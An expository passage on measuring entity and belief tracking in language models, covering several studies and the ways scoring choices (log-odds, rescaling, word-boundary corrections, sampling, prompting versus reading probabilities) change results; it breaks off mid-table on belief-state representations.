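Each of these passages has one object that moves once. The stories in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) have up to four objects in four places and don't involve beliefs. In one, Sophia puts a key in a basket, where she notices a photo. She moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag. The reader then has to say where one of the objects is.

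To test base models, the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to two whole continuations. After a story in which Emma moves a wallet from a bag to a box, the right continuation has her pick it up from the box and the wrong one from the bag. People also chose between options, after reading the story for up to 40 seconds.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 53.5% |
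| People | 79.3% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 89.6% |

A Pythia model with only 410 million parameters did as well as people, and two models with about 70 billion, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, made almost no errors. People's accuracy fell from 89% on the simplest stories to 76% on stories with three objects. The smaller models also did worse as the number of objects and moves grew.

Associations between objects and places don't explain these scores. The researchers replaced the ordinary objects with nonsense words such as "gallel", or with things that can't go in a drawer, such as a volcano or justice. The models assigned these stories far lower probabilities, but their accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points.

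However, a model could use a different shortcut to reject some of the wrong continuations, which is to prefer words that are already in the text. In three of the five complete pairs that the paper prints as examples, the wrong continuation has the character pick up the object from a place the story never mentioned. In the wallet story, the wrong continuation starts from the bag where the wallet used to be, but ends with Emma putting the wallet in a basket the story never mentioned. The test would be stricter if it used only places from the story and always made the old location the wrong answer.

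Even with that reservation, the results fit well with those of Rivière and colleagues, who found that Pythia models of every size scored about 50% on the belief passages by the end of training. The largest has 12 billion parameters, as does the model that scored 89.6% here. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a model can follow objects well while making little use of who saw them move.

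The measured ability also depends heavily on the task. Drożdż and Heilbron cite earlier work in which models trained only on text, even with 175 billion parameters, failed to track the contents of numbered boxes through a list of instructions. The researchers argue that this task is closer to running a program than to reading a story.

High accuracy at the end of a story doesn't show that a model updates a record as it reads. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined models' internal computations and found that the models gather facts only once the query makes clear which ones are relevant.

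### The peanut in love

Besides locations, a story can establish that a peanut has feelings, and then "the peanut was in love" makes more sense than "the peanut was salted". In *When Peanuts Fall in Love*, Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006) used stories like this to test how quickly people let a story override what they know about the world. They measured the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins and is larger when the word fits its context poorly.

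In their first experiment, people listened to 60 Dutch stories in which a woman talks to either a man or an object. In one story, a psychotherapist sees a patient with emotional problems, who is either a sailor or a yacht. The yacht produced a larger N400 than the sailor in the first sentence, but the difference had disappeared by the third sentence and was still absent in the fifth.

That result may have come from listeners hearing the word "yacht" several times. The second experiment avoided this problem by measuring the response to a new word near the end of each story. Forty-two students heard stories such as one about a peanut that danced and sang about a girl he had just met. "Salted" then produced a larger N400 than "in love", although "salted" is normally the more likely description of a peanut.

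Nieuwland and Van Berkum explain this with a situation model, a mental record of how things stand in a story. On this view, listeners update their record to give the peanut human traits, which makes "in love" easy to understand. Almost all the listeners reported thinking of the objects as cartoon-like characters.

Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, asked whether the effect requires a situation model. The story contains words such as "singing", "crazy" and "cute", which tend to occur in the same texts as "in love". Those words might make "in love" easier to process even for a listener who had lost track of the peanut.

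They tested this with two measures on the original Dutch stories. One was the surprisal of the critical word in six language models. The other used word vectors, which are lists of numbers calculated from the company that each word keeps in a large body of text, so that words from similar contexts have similar lists. The researchers averaged the vectors of all the words before the critical word, and measured how far the critical word's vector was from that average:

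cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here *a* is the average vector, *b* is the critical word's vector, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction. In a made-up example, each vector has only two numbers, one for romance and one for food. "In love" is (3, 0) and "salted" is (0, 3).

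| Context | Average vector | Distance to "in love" | Distance to "salted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The peanut was" alone | (1, 4) | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| The whole story | (4, 1) | 0.03 | 0.76 |

The story reverses which word is closer, but this calculation doesn't represent a peanut with feelings. An average doesn't even preserve word order or who did what.

Michaelov and colleagues looked in the real data for a reduction, where adding the story weakens the ordinary word's advantage, and a reversal, where the advantage shifts to the word that fits the story, as it did in people.

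| Measure | Reduction | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal in six language models | all six | two |
| Distance in three sets of word vectors | all three | two |

So word statistics can reproduce the pattern in people's brain responses, and a calculation that ignores word order is sometimes enough. This doesn't show that people rely on such statistics. Michaelov and colleagues conclude only that the peanut study is weaker evidence for situation models than researchers had believed. Likewise, when a language model gives "in love" a high probability, that is poor evidence that it has recorded anything about the peanut in the story.

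However, averaged word vectors couldn't do as well on the location queries. The average is almost the same whether the query is about the start or the end of the story, so it would favour the same place both times. Correct answers to location queries are therefore better evidence that a model tracks the story's events.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, repeated both experiments in English with ten models, the largest of which had 30 billion parameters. In one story, a diamond tells a girl that he likes to eat erasers. At the end of such stories, all the models gave adjectives like "foolish" lower surprisal (negative log probability) on average than ones like "valuable", and the large models gave them lower surprisal in over 90% of the stories. Without the story, the pattern was reversed.

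The same researchers then cut the story down to one clue, so that fewer words could build up an association. They compared the next-word probabilities after three kinds of text:

- "The chair began to"
- "The chair spoke and began to"
- "The woman began to", or the same with another word for a person

In every model, adding "spoke" brought the probabilities closer to those for a person. After a kilt "commented", the most likely next word in one model was "walk". But the effect was uneven, and after a telephone "sighed", the most likely next word was still "ring".

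One verb leaves less room for word association than a whole love story does, but "spoke" might still make "laugh" more likely whoever is speaking. Another test of the association explanation would be to keep the romantic words but apply them to a different character. If a woman eating a peanut sings about a man she has just met, a model that follows the story should give "salted" a higher probability than "in love", whereas the averaged vectors would probably still favour "in love".

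### Things that a story says do not exist

A reader also has to keep track of whether the things a story mentions exist in it. If a story says Michael baked a cake, the next sentence can describe the cake, but not if it says he didn't bake one. In *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, Schuster and Linzen (2022) tested whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 distinguish these two cases.

They compared a continuation about the cake, "and it was the best thing at the picnic", after "Michael baked a cake" and after "Michael didn't bake a cake". The two openings might differ in how predictable their continuations are in general, so the researchers added a control that makes sense after both, "and it's not a big deal". They then calculated the cake continuation's share of the two probabilities:

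share = P(cake continuation) / [P(cake continuation) + P(control)]

For example, if the cake continuation has a probability of 0.0006 and the control has 0.0002, the cake continuation's share of the total is 0.75. That share should be lower when Michael didn't bake anything.

The models passed this test for almost all the items with "didn't", and for "wants to bake" and "failed to bake". They performed at about chance on the contrast between "I know that Michael baked a cake" and "I doubt that Michael baked a cake", though people's answers were also less clear on that contrast.

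A model could pass by learning that sentences with "didn't" often lead to phrases like "it's not a big deal". The next experiment ruled this out by putting something that exists and something that doesn't in the same sentence. For example, Mary finds a shirt at the store but doesn't find a hat, and the continuation is either "The shirt is blue" or "The hat is blue". The researchers made four versions by swapping the two nouns and changing which half of the sentence came first.

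People chose correctly almost every time. GPT-3 scored above chance on all four contrasts but well short of perfect, and it did much worse when it had to get all four versions right. The smallest GPT-2 model preferred the same continuation in all four versions, regardless of what Mary had found, 52% of the time. GPT-3 did so 7% of the time.

These comparisons use continuations that a model might never produce, so Schuster and Linzen also had the models write their own sentences, each beginning with "The". About 21% of the references in GPT-3's sentences were to the thing that didn't exist, and 52% were to the thing that did. In one example, Chris knitted a hat but failed to knit a bag, and GPT-3 then described the bag as not stuffed.

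Later models do better on the basic distinction. In *LIEDER* (2024), a follow-up, all the models almost always gave a lower probability to a sentence about, for example, "the dog" when the story had no dog. They had more trouble when the story had two dogs, which also makes "the dog" odd because it could mean either one. A model that only checks whether a dog exists, without counting dogs, would make this error.

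Similar effects appear when a story contradicts an event without denying that something exists. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) compared the probability of the same sentence after two versions of a story, one of which made the sentence incoherent. Every model assigned the sentence a lower probability after that version.

But a low probability alone doesn't mean that a model treats an event as impossible. A sentence about a stamp discovering the cure for a disease describes something impossible, but it is also unusual and uses words that seldom occur together. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) separated these factors and found that models' predictions do not reliably distinguish impossible events from merely improbable ones. Schuster and Linzen's swapped nouns help with this problem, because "The hat is blue" is equally ordinary whether Mary found the hat or the shirt.

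## How the scoring method changes the result

Researchers score next-word probabilities in several ways. Kosinski plotted the probability of each candidate word, Trott and colleagues compared two locations by their log-odds, and Schuster and Linzen calculated one continuation's share of a total probability. The same prediction can look strong under one of these scores and very weak under another.

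### One prediction, five scores

Take the popcorn story at the point where Sam has read the misleading label and can't see into the bag. She tells a friend that she has found a bag full of something, and the right next word is "chocolate". Two imaginary models give these probabilities:

| Next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| chocolate | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| popcorn | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| delicious | 0.03 | 0.40 |
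| any other word | 0.07 | 0.57 |

Here are five ways to score them:

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of "chocolate" and "popcorn" | 60% and 30% | 2% and 1% |
| The same two, rescaled to add up to 100% | 67% and 33% | 67% and 33% |
| Log-odds (natural logarithm) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Likeliest word | chocolate | delicious |
| Expected counts in 1,000 samples | 600 and 300 | 20 and 10 |

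Rescaling divides each candidate's probability by the sum of the two, so for Model B the share of "chocolate" is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01), or 67%. The model's original probability for "chocolate" is only 2%, and 97% of its probability is on words other than the two candidates. A reader who sees only the rescaled figure may think that Model B would produce "chocolate" two times out of three. Log-odds also don't show how small both probabilities are, because they depend only on the ratio between them.

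Model B's log-odds can still show sensitivity if they reliably fall when Sam looks inside the bag, but describing the 67% as the model's confidence would be a mistake.

The choice of score sometimes makes little difference. GPT-3 gave the right location a higher probability than the wrong one in 74.5% of the 192 passages by Trott and colleagues, and the right location was its most likely next word in 73.4%, a difference of two passages. The second score can't exceed the first, because a word that is more probable than every other word is also more probable than the wrong location. Each passage mentions both locations twice, so other words were seldom likely to come next. A query about what is in a bag has a wider range of plausible next words.

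### Different wordings of the same answer

Model B's most likely next word, "delicious", doesn't settle what Sam thinks is in the bag, because either "chocolate" or "popcorn" could follow it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe the general problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Probabilities add up to one, so different wordings of the same answer take probability from each other. When they asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, it gave "Canada" a lower probability than "USA" but a higher one than "U.S. of A.", a rare way to write the right answer.

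In this invented example, Sam has looked inside the bag, so the right answer is popcorn:

| Completion | Probability |
|---|---|
| chocolate | 0.30 |
| popcorn | 0.25 |
| fluffy popcorn | 0.15 |
| snacks | 0.20 |
| anything else | 0.10 |

If a researcher compares only the probabilities of "chocolate" and "popcorn", the model's answer is scored as wrong. Adding the probability of "fluffy popcorn" to that of "popcorn" gives 0.40, against 0.30 for "chocolate", so the answer is scored as right. "Snacks" could mean either food, and counting it as chocolate would make the score wrong again.

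*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple way to check whether other wordings could change a model's answer. The check compares the probability outside the candidate answers with the gap between the top two candidates. If the outside probability is smaller than the gap, other wordings can't change the answer, because the runner-up would still be behind even if it received all of that probability. Model A passes, with 0.10 outside the candidates and a gap of 0.30. Model B fails, with 0.97 outside and a gap of 0.01. The case where Sam has looked into the bag also fails, with 0.45 outside and a gap of 0.05.

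Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the candidate answers before the query raised their total probability but made some models less accurate, including the base model OPT 30B. A high total therefore shows that a model has identified which answers are allowed, but not that it will choose the right one.

Holtzman and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to divide each candidate's probability by its probability after a short neutral text:

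score = P(candidate after the story and query) / P(candidate after the neutral text)

The score measures how much the story raises the probability of each candidate, so a rare wording is no longer at a disadvantage. With the largest GPT-3 model, using this score raised accuracy on school science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on a test of choosing how a passage continues.

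For belief stories, the correction can change accuracy without changing sensitivity. Suppose "chocolate" is twice as likely as "popcorn" when Sam can't see into the bag and half as likely when she looks inside. The model gets both stories right. If "chocolate" is four times as likely after the neutral text, dividing by four gives corrected ratios of 0.5 and 0.125, so the model gets the false-belief story wrong. But the ratio is still four times as high in the false-belief story as in the other. The correction affects both stories equally, which is another reason to compare matched stories instead of relying on accuracy alone.

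### Long words and word boundaries

When a candidate answer has several tokens, some researchers average the tokens' log-probabilities instead of multiplying their probabilities, so that long answers don't lose just for being long. The two methods can favour different answers. Suppose a model gives "tool" a probability of 0.4 and then "box" 0.5, and gives the single token "drawer" 0.30. Multiplying gives "toolbox" a probability of 0.20, so "drawer" scores higher. But the average log-probability is −0.80 for "toolbox" and −1.20 for "drawer", so averaging favours "toolbox".

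Scoring an answer by the product of its token probabilities or by a per-token average can matter a great deal when the answer is long. In tests by Holtzman and colleagues, averaging raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on passage continuation but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on an easier set of science questions. When the answer is a single location, the product is the more natural choice because it is the probability of the word.

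Even a single token can cause trouble. In the GPT models and many others, a token that starts a word includes the space before it, but nothing marks where the word ends. If a tokenizer splits "boxcar" into "box" and "car", the probability of the token "box" includes the cases where the word turns out to be "boxcar". Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive a correction:

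P(word) = P(its tokens) × P(a new word starts after them) / P(a new word starts before them)

For these purposes, the end of the text counts as the start of a new word. The last term allows for the chance that the word before the candidate isn't finished, for instance if "the" turns into "theatre". Here is an invented example for "Sean thinks the book is in the":

| | box | basket |
|---|---|---|
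| Probability of the word's token | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Probability that a new word starts after it | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Probability that a new word starts before it | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Corrected probability | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The correction reverses the answer because some of the probability counted for "box" belonged to longer words. The term for what comes before the candidate is the same for both words, so it cancels out of their log-odds.

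A researcher also has to decide what marks the end of a word. Pimentel and Meister note that punctuation can count as a boundary, which matters for query sentences because the most likely token after the location is often a full stop. If only a space counted, the probability of "box." would be left out of the score for "box". Kouwenhoven and colleagues applied the correction to their false-belief passages, but they describe each location as a word delimited by white space, so it is unclear how they treated full stops.

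Pimentel and Meister corrected the probabilities in two earlier analyses, one of reading times and one of word lengths. The measurements changed significantly, but the conclusions did not. The correction is therefore unlikely to overturn a large effect. It matters more for accuracy, because a small change can reverse the model's answer to a passage when the candidates have nearly equal probabilities.

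How a researcher handles the space before the answer can also affect the score. The researcher can end the query with "the" and score the token for "box" that includes the space, or put the space in the query and score "box" without it. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, compares two such treatments. It also uses different prompts for base and instruction-tuned models, because the format for instruction-tuned models includes special markers between the user's text and the reply.

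### Counting samples

When researchers can't get probabilities directly, they can generate many completions and count the answers, as Kosinski did with GPT-4. This also resolves some ambiguous wording, because a completion such as "delicious chocolate" shows what "delicious" describes.

The counts match the model's probabilities only at the right settings. One setting, the temperature T, divides every score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which raises the ratio between any two words' probabilities to the power 1/T. If "chocolate" is twice as likely as "popcorn" at a temperature of 1, it is four times as likely at 0.5 and 32 times as likely at 0.2. At a temperature close to zero, the model nearly always produces its most likely word, so a modest preference looks like certainty. Some systems also discard unlikely words before sampling, so Model B might never produce "chocolate"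 or "popcorn".

Comparing small probabilities by sampling also takes many samples. In 1,000 samples, Model B should produce "chocolate" about 20 times and "popcorn" about 10 times, but there is roughly a 4% chance that "popcorn" comes up at least as often as "chocolate". Reading the probabilities directly would show the twofold difference at once, so it helps most when the candidates are rare.

### Reading probabilities or asking the model

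A researcher can also ask a model a question and record its answer. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this approach with reading probabilities directly, on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. For example, a direct grammar test might compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The prompted version would quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that answered such questions perfectly would give the same probabilities in both versions.

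Hu and Levy tested six models in two ways, by reading their next-word probabilities directly and by asking them questions about language. The direct method usually scored as well or better, and the further a question was from simple next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct ones. Hu and Levy conclude that a model that fails to answer a question about language may still have the knowledge but be unable to report it. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that a model's errors do reflect what it knows, because more time would not help it correct them. Hu and Levy reply that models can correct some errors when they write out their reasoning first, and this reply is stronger now that developers train models to do so.

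Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters on pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared the sentences' probabilities, while larger models did better when asked about the sentences' grammaticality. The advantage Hu and Levy found for direct probabilities may therefore partly reflect how poorly earlier and smaller models answered questions.

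The two methods also disagreed about individual sentences. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 means two methods agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 means they always agree. Two methods can have the same high accuracy and still make largely different mistakes. If each method were right on 90% of the pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of the pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to 86.5%.

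Song and colleagues then tested whether models have special access to their own probabilities. If they do, a model's answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random starting point. The researchers found no such advantage. Asking a model which of two words it considers more likely therefore isn't the same as reading its probabilities. They did not test the largest commercial models, which might behave differently.

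Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same comparison for what sentences imply. For example, calling a film good usually implies that it isn't excellent. Cho tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on 6,000 sets of sentences, using 60 pairs of words such as "good" and "excellent". Direct probabilities gave lower accuracy than questions in nearly every condition, the opposite of Hu and Levy's result.

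The design probably explains some of this reversal. For the direct score, Cho compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". The first sentence is the correct one, but it has an extra word, which tends to lower its probability. A writer who has just called a film good may also have little reason to add that it isn't excellent, even if every reader would infer it.

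The version that offered both sentences may also have been too easy, because Cho's examples and scoring formula put the correct sentence first. A model that always preferred "1" would score 100%, and some of the Qwen2 models scored close to that. Hu and Levy, and Song and colleagues, avoided this problem by presenting the options in both orders.

Researchers still use both direct probabilities and prompted questions. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) relies on direct probabilities, citing Hu and Levy's findings. But these probabilities can't always distinguish the possible answers. In an example from *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025), a text about John and Bill continues with "he". The model gives "he" a single probability that covers both men, so the researchers had to ask the model which man was meant.

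For grammar, there is at least a theoretical reason to treat the probabilities as the standard, because they determine which sentences a model produces. This reason is weaker for beliefs, since the probability of "garage" after "David thinks the wine is in the" also depends on what writers tend to write. The answer to a question, meanwhile, depends on how well the model handles questions. The grammar results also show that two methods can have similar average scores but give different answers on many items, so a comparison on belief stories should check whether the methods agree on each passage.

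### When the first word isn't the answer

Many tests label the possible answers A, B, C and so on, then record which letter is most probable as the first token of the model's reply. This assumes that the reply begins with the letter of the chosen answer, but a post-trained model may start with "Sure" or decline to answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the likeliest letter with the answer that each model actually wrote. On questions from opinion surveys, the two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explain part of the difference, but not all of it. The researchers also used MMLU, a large set of exam questions:

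| Model | Likeliest letter differs from written answer | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of likeliest letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion parameters | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The two scoring methods give the smallest model accuracy scores only six points apart, although more than half of its answers differ between them. The choice of method would affect an analysis that uses the answer to each question, such as a regression on the log-odds, far more than it affects average accuracy.

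Telling a model to start with a letter reduced the mismatch between its likeliest first letter and its written answer for most models, but did not remove it. Adding an example of the format increased the mismatch for most of them. When the example ended with "Answer: C", the likeliest letter for the largest Llama 2 model was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% with the instruction alone. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the letters.

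In five of the six models, written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the researchers shuffled the options. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found written answers more robust to changes in the questions. The exception was a Mistral model whose first tokens matched its written answers, where both methods were about equally robust.

These results don't apply directly to query sentences, which have no lettered options. But a similar mismatch can occur if a researcher sends "David thinks the wine is in the" to a chat model as a user's message. The model might begin its reply with "Based on the story", leaving both "garage" and "fridge" with tiny probabilities. The researcher can avoid this by placing the query sentence at the start of the model's reply. Song and colleagues similarly added "My answer is" for their questions and read the probabilities after those words.

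Writing the start of the model's reply for it fixes where the answer appears, but the model might never have started its reply that way. Researchers can check how much this matters by also letting the model reply freely to a sample of the stories.

### Post-training and hidden reasoning

Post-training can concentrate nearly all the probability on a single first token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on school maths problems. In the instruction-tuned version, the most likely first token had a probability of 0.995, and the twentieth most likely had a probability of about 0.0000003. The base model's probabilities were much less concentrated.

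The researchers then made the instruction-tuned model start with less likely tokens. It solved about the same share of problems whichever token it started with. The 0.995 therefore reflected a strong preference for one starting token and had little to do with whether the solution would be right.

Reasoning before the answer changes what the probability refers to. A model that reasons first can write many different chains of reasoning, and its overall probability of answering "garage" is an average over all of them:

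P(garage) = P(reasoning 1) × P(garage after reasoning 1) + P(reasoning 2) × P(garage after reasoning 2) + …

In an invented example, 80% of a model's chains of reasoning conclude that David missed the move, and 20% conclude that he saw it. The probability of "garage" is 0.99 after the first conclusion and 0.01 after the second. The overall probability of "garage" is therefore 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.79.

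The probability read after a single chain of reasoning will be 0.99 or 0.01, usually because the reasoning has already stated the answer and the last step only repeats it. Such an extreme value therefore doesn't show that the model is almost certain. Reading the probability before any reasoning gives a different number, perhaps 0.55, which is the chance that the model would give that answer if it had to respond at once. Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured their reasoning models this way, so their results don't show how those models would answer after reasoning about the story.

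Researchers can estimate the overall probability of an answer by letting the model reason and answer many times, then counting how often it gives that answer. This works even when a company hides the reasoning, because the count uses only the final answers. But researchers then cannot check whether two different answers came from different accounts of what David saw.

### Which models provide probabilities

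Companies that offer models over the internet decide how much of the probability distribution users can see, and have changed this with little warning. In 2023, OpenAI stopped letting users of one GPT-3.5 model get the log-probability of a token of their choice. Two days later, a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper on the value of such measurements.

*MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, reports which models' log-probabilities were available. OpenAI provided them for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens at each position. None were provided for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The same was true of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, although its developers had published its weights.

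The twenty most likely tokens usually include the lettered options, but they can easily leave out a location. A researcher then knows only that the location is no more likely than the twentieth token, and can't calculate the log-odds. Treating the missing probability as zero would wrongly make the log-odds infinite.

The companies have since released newer models, which may not offer the same access. A researcher who wants to use a current commercial model therefore has to check the documentation for that exact version to see whether it provides probabilities, including when the model reasons. The two large false-belief studies from 2026, by Trott and colleagues and by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, avoided this problem by using open-weight models.

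### What a study should report

*JET* (2026), which concerns how models choose between candidate answers, describes its scoring rule precisely. It states that the denominator includes the whole vocabulary, that the method uses no sampling or temperature change, and that the score comes from the text of the answer instead of a letter. It also gives the position of the answer in the model's reply.

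For a study of beliefs in stories, other researchers need the following details to check the scores:

- The exact text given to the model, including spaces, any markers around the user's message, and whether the query sentence comes in that message or in the reply.
- The exact version of the model, the date of the test, and whether the model reasoned before answering.
- The tokens in each candidate, the rule for combining them, and any correction for word boundaries, including how it treats a full stop.
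- The log-probability of each candidate in every passage, along with the likeliest word.
- For sampled answers, the number of samples, the temperature, any filtering of unlikely words, and the rule for sorting answers such as "fluffy popcorn" and "snacks".

The log-probabilities are especially useful because other researchers can use them to calculate the rescaled percentages, the log-odds and the total probability of the candidates. Researchers can't recover the log-probabilities from a rescaled percentage alone, since 67% could have come from probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 or of 0.02 and 0.01.

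## What matching predictions leave open about a model's internal states

Even a complete set of log-probabilities doesn't show how the model produced them. Two processes that give "basket" the same probability in the cat story may give different answers in untested stories, so it matters which one the model uses.

### The same probability from different beliefs

Suppose John can believe only that the cat is in the basket or that it is in the box. A model that tracked his belief could calculate the probability of the word "basket" in two parts and add them up:

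P("basket") = P(he believes basket) × P("basket" if he believes basket) + P(he believes box) × P("basket" if he believes box)

Each part multiplies a probability about John by a probability about writers, who don't always name the place a character has in mind. In general, the sum runs over every belief the character might have (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(word | story, query) = Σ P(belief | story) × P(word | belief, query)

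Three invented models show how different values can lead to the same output.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that John believes the cat is in the basket | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "basket" if he believes that | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Probability of "basket" if he believes it is in the box | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Overall probability of "basket" | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

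Model A assigns a higher probability than Model B to John holding a particular belief, but a lower probability to writers continuing the story in line with that belief. Model C's prediction doesn't depend on what John believes.

Adding more query sentences doesn't solve the problem, because each one provides one new number but brings in two new unknowns, the two probabilities about writers. A better approach is to measure those probabilities separately, using stories that state John's belief outright. Model A would give "basket" 0.80 when the story states that he believes the cat is in the basket, and 0.10 when it states that he believes it is in the box. The researcher can then solve for the remaining unknown in the original story:

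P(he believes basket) = (0.73 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.90

Model C would give 0.73 in both of the extra stories, which would reveal that it ignores John's belief.

This calculation assumes that the query sentence works the same way in all the stories and that the model has an estimate of John's belief. Anyone can write a model's output as a sum over beliefs, even if the model calculated it in some other way.

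### Two mechanisms for the cat story

Two simple mechanisms would both pass the cat story. One records where each character last saw the cat. The other needs no record of what anyone saw, because it repeats the last place where the character named in the query put something down or picked something up.

In the original story, John puts the cat in the basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to the box. Both mechanisms give the right answer for John and for Mark, so a researcher has to add a sentence to the story to tell the mechanisms apart.

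| Story | Character in the query | Where the character last saw the cat | Where the character last handled something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | John | basket | basket |
| Original | Mark | box | box |
| John watches Mark move the cat | John | box | basket |
| John puts his scarf in the box before he leaves | John | basket | box |

The sentence "John watches Mark move the cat" distinguishes between the two mechanisms. GPT-3.5 passed this test on Kosinski's curve, but it might have been responding to the statement that John was watching. The sentence about the scarf avoids this problem because it doesn't mention seeing and the cat stays where it is.

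The passages by Trott and colleagues already contain something similar. When Sean puts the book in the box and then takes the sweater from the basket, a model that repeated the last place he used would favour "basket". GPT-3's log-odds instead shifted towards the place the passage mentioned first.

A record of what each character last saw isn't quite a record of beliefs, and it can't explain why GPT-4 answered correctly when Mark told John about the move. But GPT-4 might also have used a rule about who told what to whom. More than one mechanism could produce the right answers on any limited set of stories, and researchers can rule out only the ones they have thought of.

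### Different internal states behind the same prediction

Outside fiction, researchers can create data for which they know exactly what a good predictor must track. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on symbols from simple random processes. They explain the idea with a process that repeats three steps: print 0, print 1, then print either digit at random.

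An observer who starts reading partway through doesn't know which step comes next, but can work it out from the digits. After each digit, the observer multiplies the probability of each step by the chance that it would have printed that digit, rescales the results to add up to one, and moves each probability forward by one step. Shai and colleagues call the resulting set of probabilities a belief state. It describes the observer's own uncertainty about the process, not a character's false belief.

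| Digits seen | Next step prints 0 | Next step prints 1 | Next step is random | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

All three belief states predict the next digit equally badly. But if that digit is 0, an observer who had seen 0, 1 knows that the following digit will be 0, while one who had seen 1, 0 knows it will be 1. A predictor that stored only its last prediction would have lost the information it needed to predict that following digit.

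The researchers tested for this with a process that prints two random digits, followed by 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The researchers fitted a linear regression from the transformer's activations to these belief states, then checked whether states that were far apart in theory were also far apart in the activations. Distances in the activations closely matched distances between the belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect), but matched differences in the next-digit predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31.

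A model's activations can contain distinctions that its current output doesn't show. In this experiment, the distinctions appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all layers. The last layer is used to predict the next digit, which doesn't require these distinctions. Similarly, a researcher who looked for John's belief only in a model's last layer might miss it.

A similar argument applies to stories. Whether John saw the move can affect what he does several pages later, so keeping track of it would help a very good predictor with later words even when the next word doesn't depend on it. But the theory describes the best possible predictor, and real language models fall short of that. The processes in these experiments had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the transformers use these activations to update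 their predictions.

The argument also doesn't settle what form the information takes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more generally as any summary of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the past itself does. The complete text of a story meets that definition. A model could therefore predict well by looking back at the relevant sentences whenever it needed them, without keeping a short record such as "John: basket".

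*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that attention, the mechanism for drawing on earlier tokens, makes a transformer's belief updates differ from an ideal observer's. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) used processes with several hidden parts, and the transformers represented each part in its own nearly independent set of directions. The equivalent in a story would be separate records for John and Mark, but these transformers learned from artificial symbols rather than stories.

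Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote natural-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small model on the text alone and tried to read the current direction from the small model's activations.

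| | Current direction identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% |
| Model trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere | 52% |
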